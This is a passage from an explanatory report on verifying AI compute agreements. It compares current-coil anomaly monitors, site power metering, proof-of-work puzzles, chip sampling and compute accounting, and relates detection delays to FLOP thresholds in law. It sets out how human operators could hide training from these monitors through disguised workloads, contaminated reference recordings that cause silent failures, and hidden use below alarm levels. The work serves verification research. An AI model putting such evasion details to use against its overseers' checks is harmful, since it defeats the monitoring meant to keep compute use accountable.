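The two signals differ most in who controls them. Rahman and Tajdari's counter readings pass through the operator's machine. They say their result holds only if the counters resist tampering, the hardware signs the readings, and the monitoring software starts securely. A cloud company watching its customers may already meet most of these conditions, since the customers don't control the host, but an inspector watching the cloud company doesn't. The coil that measures current belongs to the verifier, so the operator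 can change the current only by changing what the GPU does. But someone has to install the coil, seal it and probably watch it on site.

### A monitor that knows only the declared work

A verifier who relies on learning from examples can miss disguises that nobody has thought of. Scher and Thiergart proposed recording the permitted work instead and flagging anything that differs from it. Kimpson tested this idea in November 2026 by recording 23.4 hours of current with a coil on an H200's supply cable.

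The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling, all with one small language model of 168 million parameters. The method works as follows:

1. Cut the recording into five-second windows and describe each by 25 features, such as how the signal is spread across frequencies.
2. Fit an isolation forest to windows of declared work. This algorithm makes random cuts through the data and gives a high score to any window that a few cuts can separate from the rest.
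3. Set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of a second set of declared windows exceed.
4. Score a new window every second, and raise the alarm when three out of five in a row are above the threshold.

The data used to fit the model included no training workloads. Kimpson then hid 188 episodes of training, each between 5 seconds and 4 minutes long, among text generation on a separate test day. The monitor detected all of them. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds. By comparison, a hash puzzle at 80 solutions a minute takes about 17 seconds to show that the solve rate has halved. On earlier recordings, the monitor also flagged at least 99.9% of the windows for each of five kinds of disguise.

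The monitor raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work, though the GPU was active for only about half an hour of that time. It raised no alarms while the GPU generated text, but that test was so short that the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour, at 95% confidence. Even one alarm per 8.8 hours would mean about 1,100 an hour across 10,000 GPUs.

The margin was also small. The threshold was 0.629, and the hidden run that most resembled declared work scored as low as 0.658, while a few windows of honest text generation scored as high as 0.68.

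An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during ordinary non-AI work. It also flagged training that discarded every update and so produced no trained model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to questions but doesn't by itself show a violation.

### Loud and silent failures

The monitor depends entirely on the recordings of declared work, and Kimpson tested what happens when they are incomplete or contaminated.

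Inspectors might forget to record the idle GPU. When idling was missing from both sets of recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle. Kimpson calls this a *loud* failure. The monitor is useless, but the verifier notices at once and can make new recordings.

Kimpson made a small change, leaving idling out of the recordings that the model learned from but keeping it in the set that fixed the threshold. The unfamiliar idle windows scored high and raised the threshold to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work either, so a verifier who saw only its output would have thought it was working perfectly.

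The monitor also failed silently when the recordings contained training. When training made up about 5% of the windows used to set the threshold, the monitor could no longer detect the hidden run that most resembled declared work. When it made up 7% of the windows the model learned from, the monitor missed full fine-tuning. The verifier therefore has to be present during the recordings and be sure that the GPU is doing only what the operator says, which is much the same problem the monitor is meant to solve.

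A verifier can test a monitor by running known training on the GPU and seeing whether the alarm goes off. This would have exposed the monitor with the idle recordings in the wrong place, which flagged only 0.17% of training windows, compared with 100% for the working one. It wouldn't have exposed the contaminated threshold, because ordinary training still scored high enough to trigger the alarm. The test has to resemble the hidden work the verifier is worried about, so the verifier still needs examples of disguised training.

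Power and current meters have problems too. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings and applied them to the new recordings. The version trained without examples of disguise completely missed one hidden training run. The version trained with them caught it, but also labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the equipment differed and the rebuilt classifier reached only 91% accuracy on the original data. Still, it suggests that a classifier needs testing on the operator's own declared work before anyone relies on it.

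Kimpson's experiment is also small compared with a real data centre. It used one GPU, one coil and one small model, and the hidden training wasn't adapted to evade the monitor. It also left out diluted low-rank adaptation, the hardest disguise to detect in both earlier studies. An operator that serves dozens of models would have to declare and record every one, preferably on several days. In a rough check, a reference made from about four minutes of text generation wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

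### One meter for a whole data centre

A verifier could avoid fitting a coil to every GPU by metering the building's supply. When thousands of GPUs train one model, they all compute at once and then draw less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second. The drop is hard to see on a single A100, only a few watts out of about 370, because that GPU has no others to wait for. In a large cluster, power may drop by around 30% in each cycle.

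Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this cycle in simulated power traces. Its frequency drifts as GPUs heat up or network links become congested, so they used a method from sonar that follows a moving tone. They divided five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measured the strength of each frequency in every frame. They then searched for the path through the frames with the highest score

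$$V = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_{k_j,\,j} - \sum_{j=2}^{N} |k_j - k_{j-1}|\right]$$

Here $k_j$ is the frequency step that the path occupies in frame $j$, and $L$ is the logarithm of the power there relative to the frame's median. The second sum penalises jumps. A real training cycle gives a strong, slowly moving line and a high score, while the irregular load from inference doesn't.

The method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A test for a fixed frequency did as well when the cycle was steady, but caught only 23% of runs once the frequency drifted by 0.4 cycles a second. The meter needs only to take two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

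The team simulated eight kinds of disguise, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step defeated the method for long. The strongest form hid 73% of five-minute windows. A verifier watches for much longer than five minutes, however, so Kimpson and colleagues combined the windows. Let $p$ be the share of 5,000 simulated windows without the large training run that score at least as high as the observed one. Each observed window contributes a factor of

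$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

and the verifier raises the alarm when the product of the factors passes 1,000. Two windows that outscore all 5,000 would be enough, since each contributes about 35. Over a day, this caught 87% of the runs with the strongest disguise, and only three of 2,000 days without the large run led to a false alarm. In a small real training experiment, the same disguise needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

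These results are less certain than those from the H200, because every power trace came from a simulation. The training part follows published measurements, but the team built the inference part itself and hasn't checked it against a real data centre. Some legitimate work, such as processing a large batch of documents, might also repeat once a second. Batteries between the GPUs and the meter could flatten the cycle, and a data centre might install them just to protect the grid. The verifier would then have to meter the GPUs' side of the batteries or the batteries themselves.

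The method also doesn't measure the size of a training run. If the rules allow small runs and forbid large ones, the verifier still has to estimate how much computation ran, which is what power measurements do worst.

### Meters and puzzles compared

| Method | What the verifier has to rely on | Cost while running | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-work puzzles | The fastest possible solve rate, and that the named GPU did the solving | GPU time and power | An upper limit on other use of one resource during the test |
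| Energy meter | The meter, and separate evidence that the declared work ran | Almost none | An upper limit on hidden computation, which is loose without further help |
| Current coil on each GPU | The coil, and honest recordings of declared work or suitable training examples | Almost none for the GPU, but many sensors to guard | That the GPU did undeclared work or training, but not how much |
| Meter for the whole site | The meter, and a threshold that fits the site | Almost none | That a large synchronised training run is probably under way |
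| On-chip counters | The GPU's firmware, the driver and the host | Almost none | The kind of work, if the readings are genuine |

Meters are clearly easier to trust, because the verifier owns them. A meter can also run all day without slowing the GPU down, which a puzzle can't. But a puzzle needs no inspector in the building and no prior recordings of the operator's work.

The energy meter works fairly well for a GPU that the operator declares idle. Only the overhead term of $\beta$ then remains, which is 0.26 on the A100. If each hidden operation uses as much energy as one in the team's language-model layer, $\beta$ falls to about 0.05. A puzzle can also give a low limit on an idle GPU, but only while it runs, and running it takes nearly full power. When the declared work is heavy and varied, the energy limit is too loose to be much use, and a coil is probably the better choice.

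A fast coil may be the worst option for privacy. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used such physical signals to recover the structure and even the parameters of neural networks. A site meter that takes two readings a second should reveal far less, though it would still show when a large training run starts and stops. As with the puzzles' solve times, a device that both sides trust could limit what leaks by reporting only alarms.

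None of these teams tested puzzles and meters together, so any benefit from combining them is an inference. The most obvious benefit would be coverage, since a few seconds of puzzles an hour would show that the GPU can deliver its full speed, and a meter could monitor for changes the rest of the time.

A coil might also help show which GPU solved a puzzle. The matrix puzzle repeats the same large multiplication, so the current in the named GPU's cable should follow a regular pattern while the answers arrive. If another GPU solved it, the pattern would appear on that GPU's cable instead. Someone would first have to test how reliably a coil can distinguish the puzzle from other heavy matrix work, such as training.

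The two methods could also interfere with each other. Kimpson's monitor flags anything undeclared, so the puzzles would probably set off the alarm. The verifier would have to include them in the recordings that the model learns from. Including them only in the recordings used to set the threshold could raise the threshold and cause the same silent failure as the idle recordings did.

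## How fast must detection be for compute rules to work?

An electrical current monitor can raise an alarm a few seconds after hidden training starts, while a hash puzzle needs about 12 minutes of answers to reveal a 10% slowdown. Whether that difference matters depends on how much computation the operator can finish in the meantime, and on what anyone can do after the alarm.

### From delay to FLOP

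Suppose undeclared work runs on $N$ GPUs that each achieve $r$ FLOP per second. If the *detection delay*, the time from the start of the work to the alarm, is $D$, the operator gains

$$F = N\,r\,D$$

An H100 training a model efficiently performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second, a little under half its peak. At that rate, $10^{25}$ FLOP, a threshold in EU law, takes about 290 days on 1,000 H100s, 29 days on 10,000 and 3 days on 100,000. The table shows how much of that training compute the operator can finish before the alarm.

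| Detection delay | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.00001% | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| 12 minutes | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 1 day | 0.35% | 3.5% | 35% |
| 30 days | 10% | 104% | 1,040% |

For a threshold of $10^{26}$, every figure is a tenth as large. Cutting the detection delay from 12 minutes to 3 seconds saves at most 0.3% of the run, even on 100,000 GPUs, but cutting it from a month to a day can determine whether the run finishes.

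The table assumes that hidden work takes over whole GPUs. Work that takes only a small share of each GPU is harder to detect, and the operator can do more of it before the alarm. At 80 puzzles a minute, a halved solve rate is detectable after about 17 seconds, when the hidden work has used 8.5 GPU-seconds on each chip. A 1% drop takes 22 hours to detect, by which time the hidden work has used about 800 GPU-seconds per chip. Across 100,000 H100s, the total is still only $3.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or 0.3% of $10^{25}$.

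Hidden work too small to trigger an alarm is a much bigger problem, and faster detection doesn't help with it. If the verifier's method can't distinguish 5% hidden use from none, an operator with 100,000 GPUs can use the equivalent of 5,000 undetected, which is enough to complete $10^{25}$ FLOP in 58 days.

### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of $10^{26}$. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used $10^{26}$.

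These rules impose duties on large training runs but don't forbid them, so detection doesn't have to be fast enough to stop a run. Under the EU act, a developer has up to two weeks to notify the European Commission after crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In two weeks, 100,000 H100s can do about $4.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, nearly five times the threshold.

None of the four requires anyone to measure GPU utilisation. Developers work out their own training totals. The revoked order came closest. It required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity above $10^{20}$ FLOP per second, roughly 100,000 H100s, but theoretical capacity doesn't show how much a cluster was used.

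Outside measurement would matter more under an international agreement that capped training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents its verification design as preparation for "potential international agreements", so the rules that would need these measurements are still mostly hypothetical.

### What a late alarm is good for

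An alarm during a forbidden training run gives the verifier a chance to stop it. Once the run is over, the model's owner can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer GPUs, as Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a plan for verifying rules on large training runs.

Detection can deter violations even when it comes late. Shavit assumes an operator that wants to break the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. For such an operator, near-certain discovery a month later is about as bad as discovery within seconds. The assumption fails if the operator would accept the penalty to get the finished model, or if a state plans to leave the agreement as soon as it has the model. Against such a state, the verifier must detect the violation early enough to act before the run ends.

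Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into parts for a weapon. Its estimates are 7–10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, one to three months for spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The agency's goals for detecting a diversion are one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. A state could convert metal before the one-month goal is reached, so inspectors partly rely on deterrence.

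For AI, the counterpart of conversion time is how long the operator's chips would take to complete a forbidden run. If the limit is $10^{25}$ FLOP, checking every few months might be enough for an operator with 1,000 H100s. An operator with 10,000 would need to be checked every week or two, and one with 100,000 would need to be checked daily.

Nuclear inspectors can detect a past diversion of plutonium because the material is still missing when they next take stock. A puzzle can't reveal past GPU use in the same way, because a GPU that trained a forbidden model last week solves puzzles today as fast as one that sat idle. Occasional checks therefore work only if something has recorded what the chip did between them.

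### Sampling chips over a training run

Shavit's plan creates such a record. The chip's firmware interrupts its work at random moments, about once every ten days on average, and copies the model's parameters from memory. The operator keeps the copy, and the chip stores a hash of it. An inspector later picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes. For each hash, the operator must document the training run that led to it in enough detail for the verifier to test whether that run would have produced those parameters.

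The inspector needs to find only one chip from a forbidden run. Suppose the operator owns $C$ chips and uses $m$ of them for the run. A run of $H$ FLOP that lasts $T$ days, on chips that each do $a$ FLOP a day, needs at least

$$m = \frac{H}{aT}$$

chips. A randomly chosen chip took part with probability $m/C$. It must also have saved a copy during the run. If copies occur $f$ times a day on average and the verifier allows $T_m$ days for detection, Shavit puts that probability at $1 - e^{-fT_m}$, or 95% for $f = 0.1$ and 30 days. The chance that $n$ independent samples all miss is then

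$$\left(1 - \frac{m}{C}\left(1 - e^{-fT_m}\right)\right)^n$$

To catch the run with probability $p$, the verifier makes this no larger than $1-p$, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left(1 - \frac{m}{C}\left(1 - e^{-fT_m}\right)\right)}$$

The verifier spreads these samples over the length of the run.

Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s carries out a forbidden training run of about $10^{25}$ FLOP. Shavit conservatively assumes that every chip runs at its peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, so the run needs only 314 chips for a year. To catch it with 90% probability, the verifier has to inspect 771 chips that year, less than 1% of the total. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, at $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, with the same probability would take about 24,300 inspections a year, while a run of $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would take only 60.

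The operator gains almost nothing by changing the length of the run. If it uses ten times as many chips for a tenth of the time, each inspection is ten times as likely to hit one of them, but only a tenth as many inspections take place during the run. Shavit calculates that stretching a run over more time improves the chance of escaping detection by less than 5%.

By the same formula, shortening the allowed detection time from 30 days to 7 nearly doubles the number of required inspections from 771, because fewer chips will have saved a copy by then. Shortening it to one day raises the number to about 7,700. The firmware could save copies more often instead, but each save briefly freezes the chip, and the rest of a synchronised training run may have to wait.

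The plan is also slower than the 30 days suggest, because they start only when training ends. Copies from the first $H$ FLOP don't show a violation, since the operator could have stopped at the limit, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least $2H$. To catch a run before it reaches the limit, a verifier can set $H$ to a fraction of the limit and inspect continuously. Setting $H$ to a tenth of the limit takes about ten times as many inspections.

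For small samples of a large fleet, the formula with Shavit's settings gives a yearly number of inspections about 2.4 times the number of forbidden runs the whole fleet could complete in a year. Shavit applies the plan to a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The number of inspectors needed would double if the world's total computing capacity doubled.

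Puzzles can't replace these inspections, but they need no visit and no new firmware. Shavit's plan requires security features that many existing chips lack, and the inspector has to be able to tell whether someone has tampered with a chip.

### Adding up the computation

Shavit's inspectors look for traces of the forbidden run. In compute accounting, the verifier looks for capacity that the declared work leaves unexplained. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the sum:

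1. Count the hours in which the chips were active, and subtract the hours that the declared work would take on efficiently run chips.
2. Estimate from power readings how many operations the chips performed, and subtract the declared operations, with an allowance for repeated ones.
3. Count the active hours, and subtract those in which power or network readings match the pattern expected from the declared work.

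Cloud companies already bill by the hour, so hours are easy to count, but it is hard to work out how many hours the declared work should take. Baker and colleagues report that a chip's utilisation, as a share of its peak FLOP, ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the program. Suppose an honest operator trains at 40% of peak, and the verifier believes that 50% is achievable. The declared work then accounts for only 80% of the hours, and the verifier becomes suspicious about the other 20%. If the verifier assumes 40% instead, a dishonest operator that can reach 50% finishes its declared work in 80% of the allowed time and has the rest free.

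Baker and colleagues would set the assumption high and help honest operators reach it, perhaps with compensation. This seems fair, though a verifier from a rival state would then be improving the operator's training software.

Counting operations avoids the problem of efficiency but doesn't distinguish recomputation from other training. In Scher and Thiergart's example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a run declared at $10^{25}$ FLOP really took $1.5 \times 10^{25}$, and the extra $5 \times 10^{24}$ could be recomputation or half of another $10^{25}$-FLOP run. An agreement could limit how much recomputation operators may do, but Baker and colleagues expect a complete ban to make training much less efficient. Answering prompts involves no recomputation, so it avoids this problem. Estimating the operations from power readings adds another large error,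 as the A100 experiments showed.

Matching patterns does not require converting anything into operations, but Baker and colleagues worry that an operator might do the declared work in fewer hours while keeping its pattern.

The share of operations a verifier can leave unexplained depends on the size of the fleet. In a year, 10,000 H100s, each running at $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second, perform about $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, so a forbidden run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would take 8% of their output. The same run would take 79% of the output of 1,000 GPUs, or 0.8% of the output of 100,000. The third of operations left unexplained in the recomputation example is therefore tolerable for the smallest of these fleets but far too much for the other two. Checking every week instead of every year doesn't help, because the operator can use the same unexplained share each week. Baker and colleagues add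 that an operator could combine unexplained use of known chips with use of hidden ones, so they suggest a safety margin on each part of the check.

### Where puzzles and reruns fit

The operator can reduce the amount of unexplained time by proving that it spent hours on something harmless, such as the verifier's puzzles or declared cryptocurrency mining. Scher and Thiergart would check the mining by proof of work too.

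A busy chip spends most of its hours on AI work, and for those hours the verifier needs to check what the operator declared. It can do this by rerunning small parts of the declared work from saved copies of the model, in a data centre that both sides trust, and comparing the results. Cankaya and colleagues propose devices that record a hash of everything entering or leaving a data centre, so that the operator can't change its account later. The verifier then asks for the data behind randomly chosen hashes and checks it, which keeps the amount of checking manageable. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks will find at least one with 96% probability, however many records there are.

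Their devices monitor only traffic entering and leaving the data centre, so they don't directly prevent hidden work inside it. They are meant to stop the results of that work from leaving unnoticed. This would make slow detection less harmful if the operator needed the resulting model somewhere else, but not if it could use the model there.

Scher and Thiergart rate how feasible each part is and how long it would take to develop:

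| Part of the accounts | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of what each chip did | High | Under 1 year |
| Proof of work for declared cryptocurrency mining | High | Under 1 year |
| Comparing power and similar readings with approved work | High | Under 2 years |
| Rerunning parts of the declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. A verifier might be able to add up the declarations within a year, but without the reruns it would have to accept many of them unchecked. The high rating for power readings also depends on letting an inspector see the operator's code while recording what approved work looks like.

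### When minutes matter

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, can take far less computation than the original training. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about $4.2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, using the standard estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token. Eight H100s can do this in about 3.6 hours, and 1,000 could in theory do it in under two minutes.

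When the job runs on eight GPUs, a chip following Shavit's plan has only a 1.5% chance of saving a copy during the job, so an inspector who picked one of those chips would probably find nothing. A 17-second puzzle test every hour would overlap with the job three or four times. But if the job ran on 1,000 GPUs, it would usually fall between two tests. Of these methods, only a continuous monitor would have a good chance of noticing the 1,000-GPU run, and the run would be over by the time an inspector responded to the alarm.

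The legal thresholds don't cover a single job of this size, which is about 0.0004% of $10^{25}$ FLOP. California does count later fine-tuning towards a model's total, so many small jobs can matter together. But a rule against a specific kind of fine-tuning, such as on data about pathogens, would need a different method from measuring GPU load, because the loads from forbidden and permitted training can look the same.

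Answering a prompt can take even less time. A reply of 1,000 tokens from the same model takes about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP, or a third of a second of arithmetic on one H100, so no measurement could stop a single dangerous answer. But a service for millions of people has to run for weeks, so a slow check could still catch a model that an agreement bars from wide use. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, partly because smaller uses could fall within the margin of error of power meters and similar sensors.

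### From the alarm to a decision

The delay that determines $F$ includes the time after the alarm, when the verifier has to find out whether it is real, both sides have to talk, and someone has to stop the work. If that takes a week, 10,000 H100s complete another 24% of the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold, and 100,000 complete 2.4 times the threshold. The difference in detection time between a puzzle and a current monitor is tiny by comparison.

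Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear evidence in steps:

1. Ask the operator for an explanation, ideally through a standing commission of experts like those in arms control.
2. Investigate the suspicious chips, staff or data centre more closely.
3. Use more intrusive methods, if the operator agrees, up to letting inspectors read its code.
4. In an emergency, demand that some or all of its chips be switched off while the investigation continues.
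5. Apply or threaten a partial penalty, so that an operator can't profit from a series of unclear violations.

These steps make sense for an operator with 1,000 GPUs, who could complete only 2.4% of a forbidden run during a week of questions. With 100,000 GPUs, the whole run takes three days, so the verifier might have to start with the pause. If the alarm is false, pausing 100,000 H100s for a day costs about $3.5 million at $1.47 an hour, the lowest rental price in Basu's survey. Pausing only the suspicious GPU may not save much, because the others in a training run often have to wait for it.

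False alarms also take up inspectors' time. A carelessly set threshold that produces 500 an hour across 10,000 GPUs would produce 4.4 million a year. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector a year, checking them would take about 4,400 inspectors. A single inspector could handle one false alarm a day. A threshold that detects violations a few minutes sooner can delay the response by weeks if the real alarm has to wait behind thousands of false ones.

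To act on an alarm within hours, the two sides would have to agree beforehand on who can order a pause, on what evidence and for how long. Reaching that agreement may be harder than building the detector. Harack and colleagues are less confident about detecting and responding to computing emergencies than about verifying ordinary rules. Even assuming five years of serious effort, their answer on emergencies is only "maybe".

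### A shorter deadline each year

Better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation. Suppose the amount needed halves every year, and an agreement is meant to prevent a model that takes $10^{25}$ FLOP to train today. With 10,000 H100s, training it takes 29 days now, but would take about 14 days in a year and less than 4 days in three years. Under Shavit's plan, the number of inspections would grow eightfold over that period, even if nobody bought another chip. Faster chips and larger fleets would shorten the deadline further.

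A legal threshold written in FLOP doesn't adjust to this. Scher and Thiergart think the size of a training run is a useful indicator of danger now but doubt it will remain good enough. If lawmakers lower the threshold to keep up, the verifier has to watch more operators, including some with only a few thousand chips. Progress in training one model across many data centres has the same effect, because chips in several small sites could then do a large run together.

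Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't permanently prevent a given ability from spreading. They would use it to watch the most advanced models, so that governments have time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before many others can build models with the same abilities. If governments need longer than expected, they suggest restricting how many AI chips companies make and buy, which they call costly. This restriction would slow the growth of $N$ and give the verifier more time to detect and respond.
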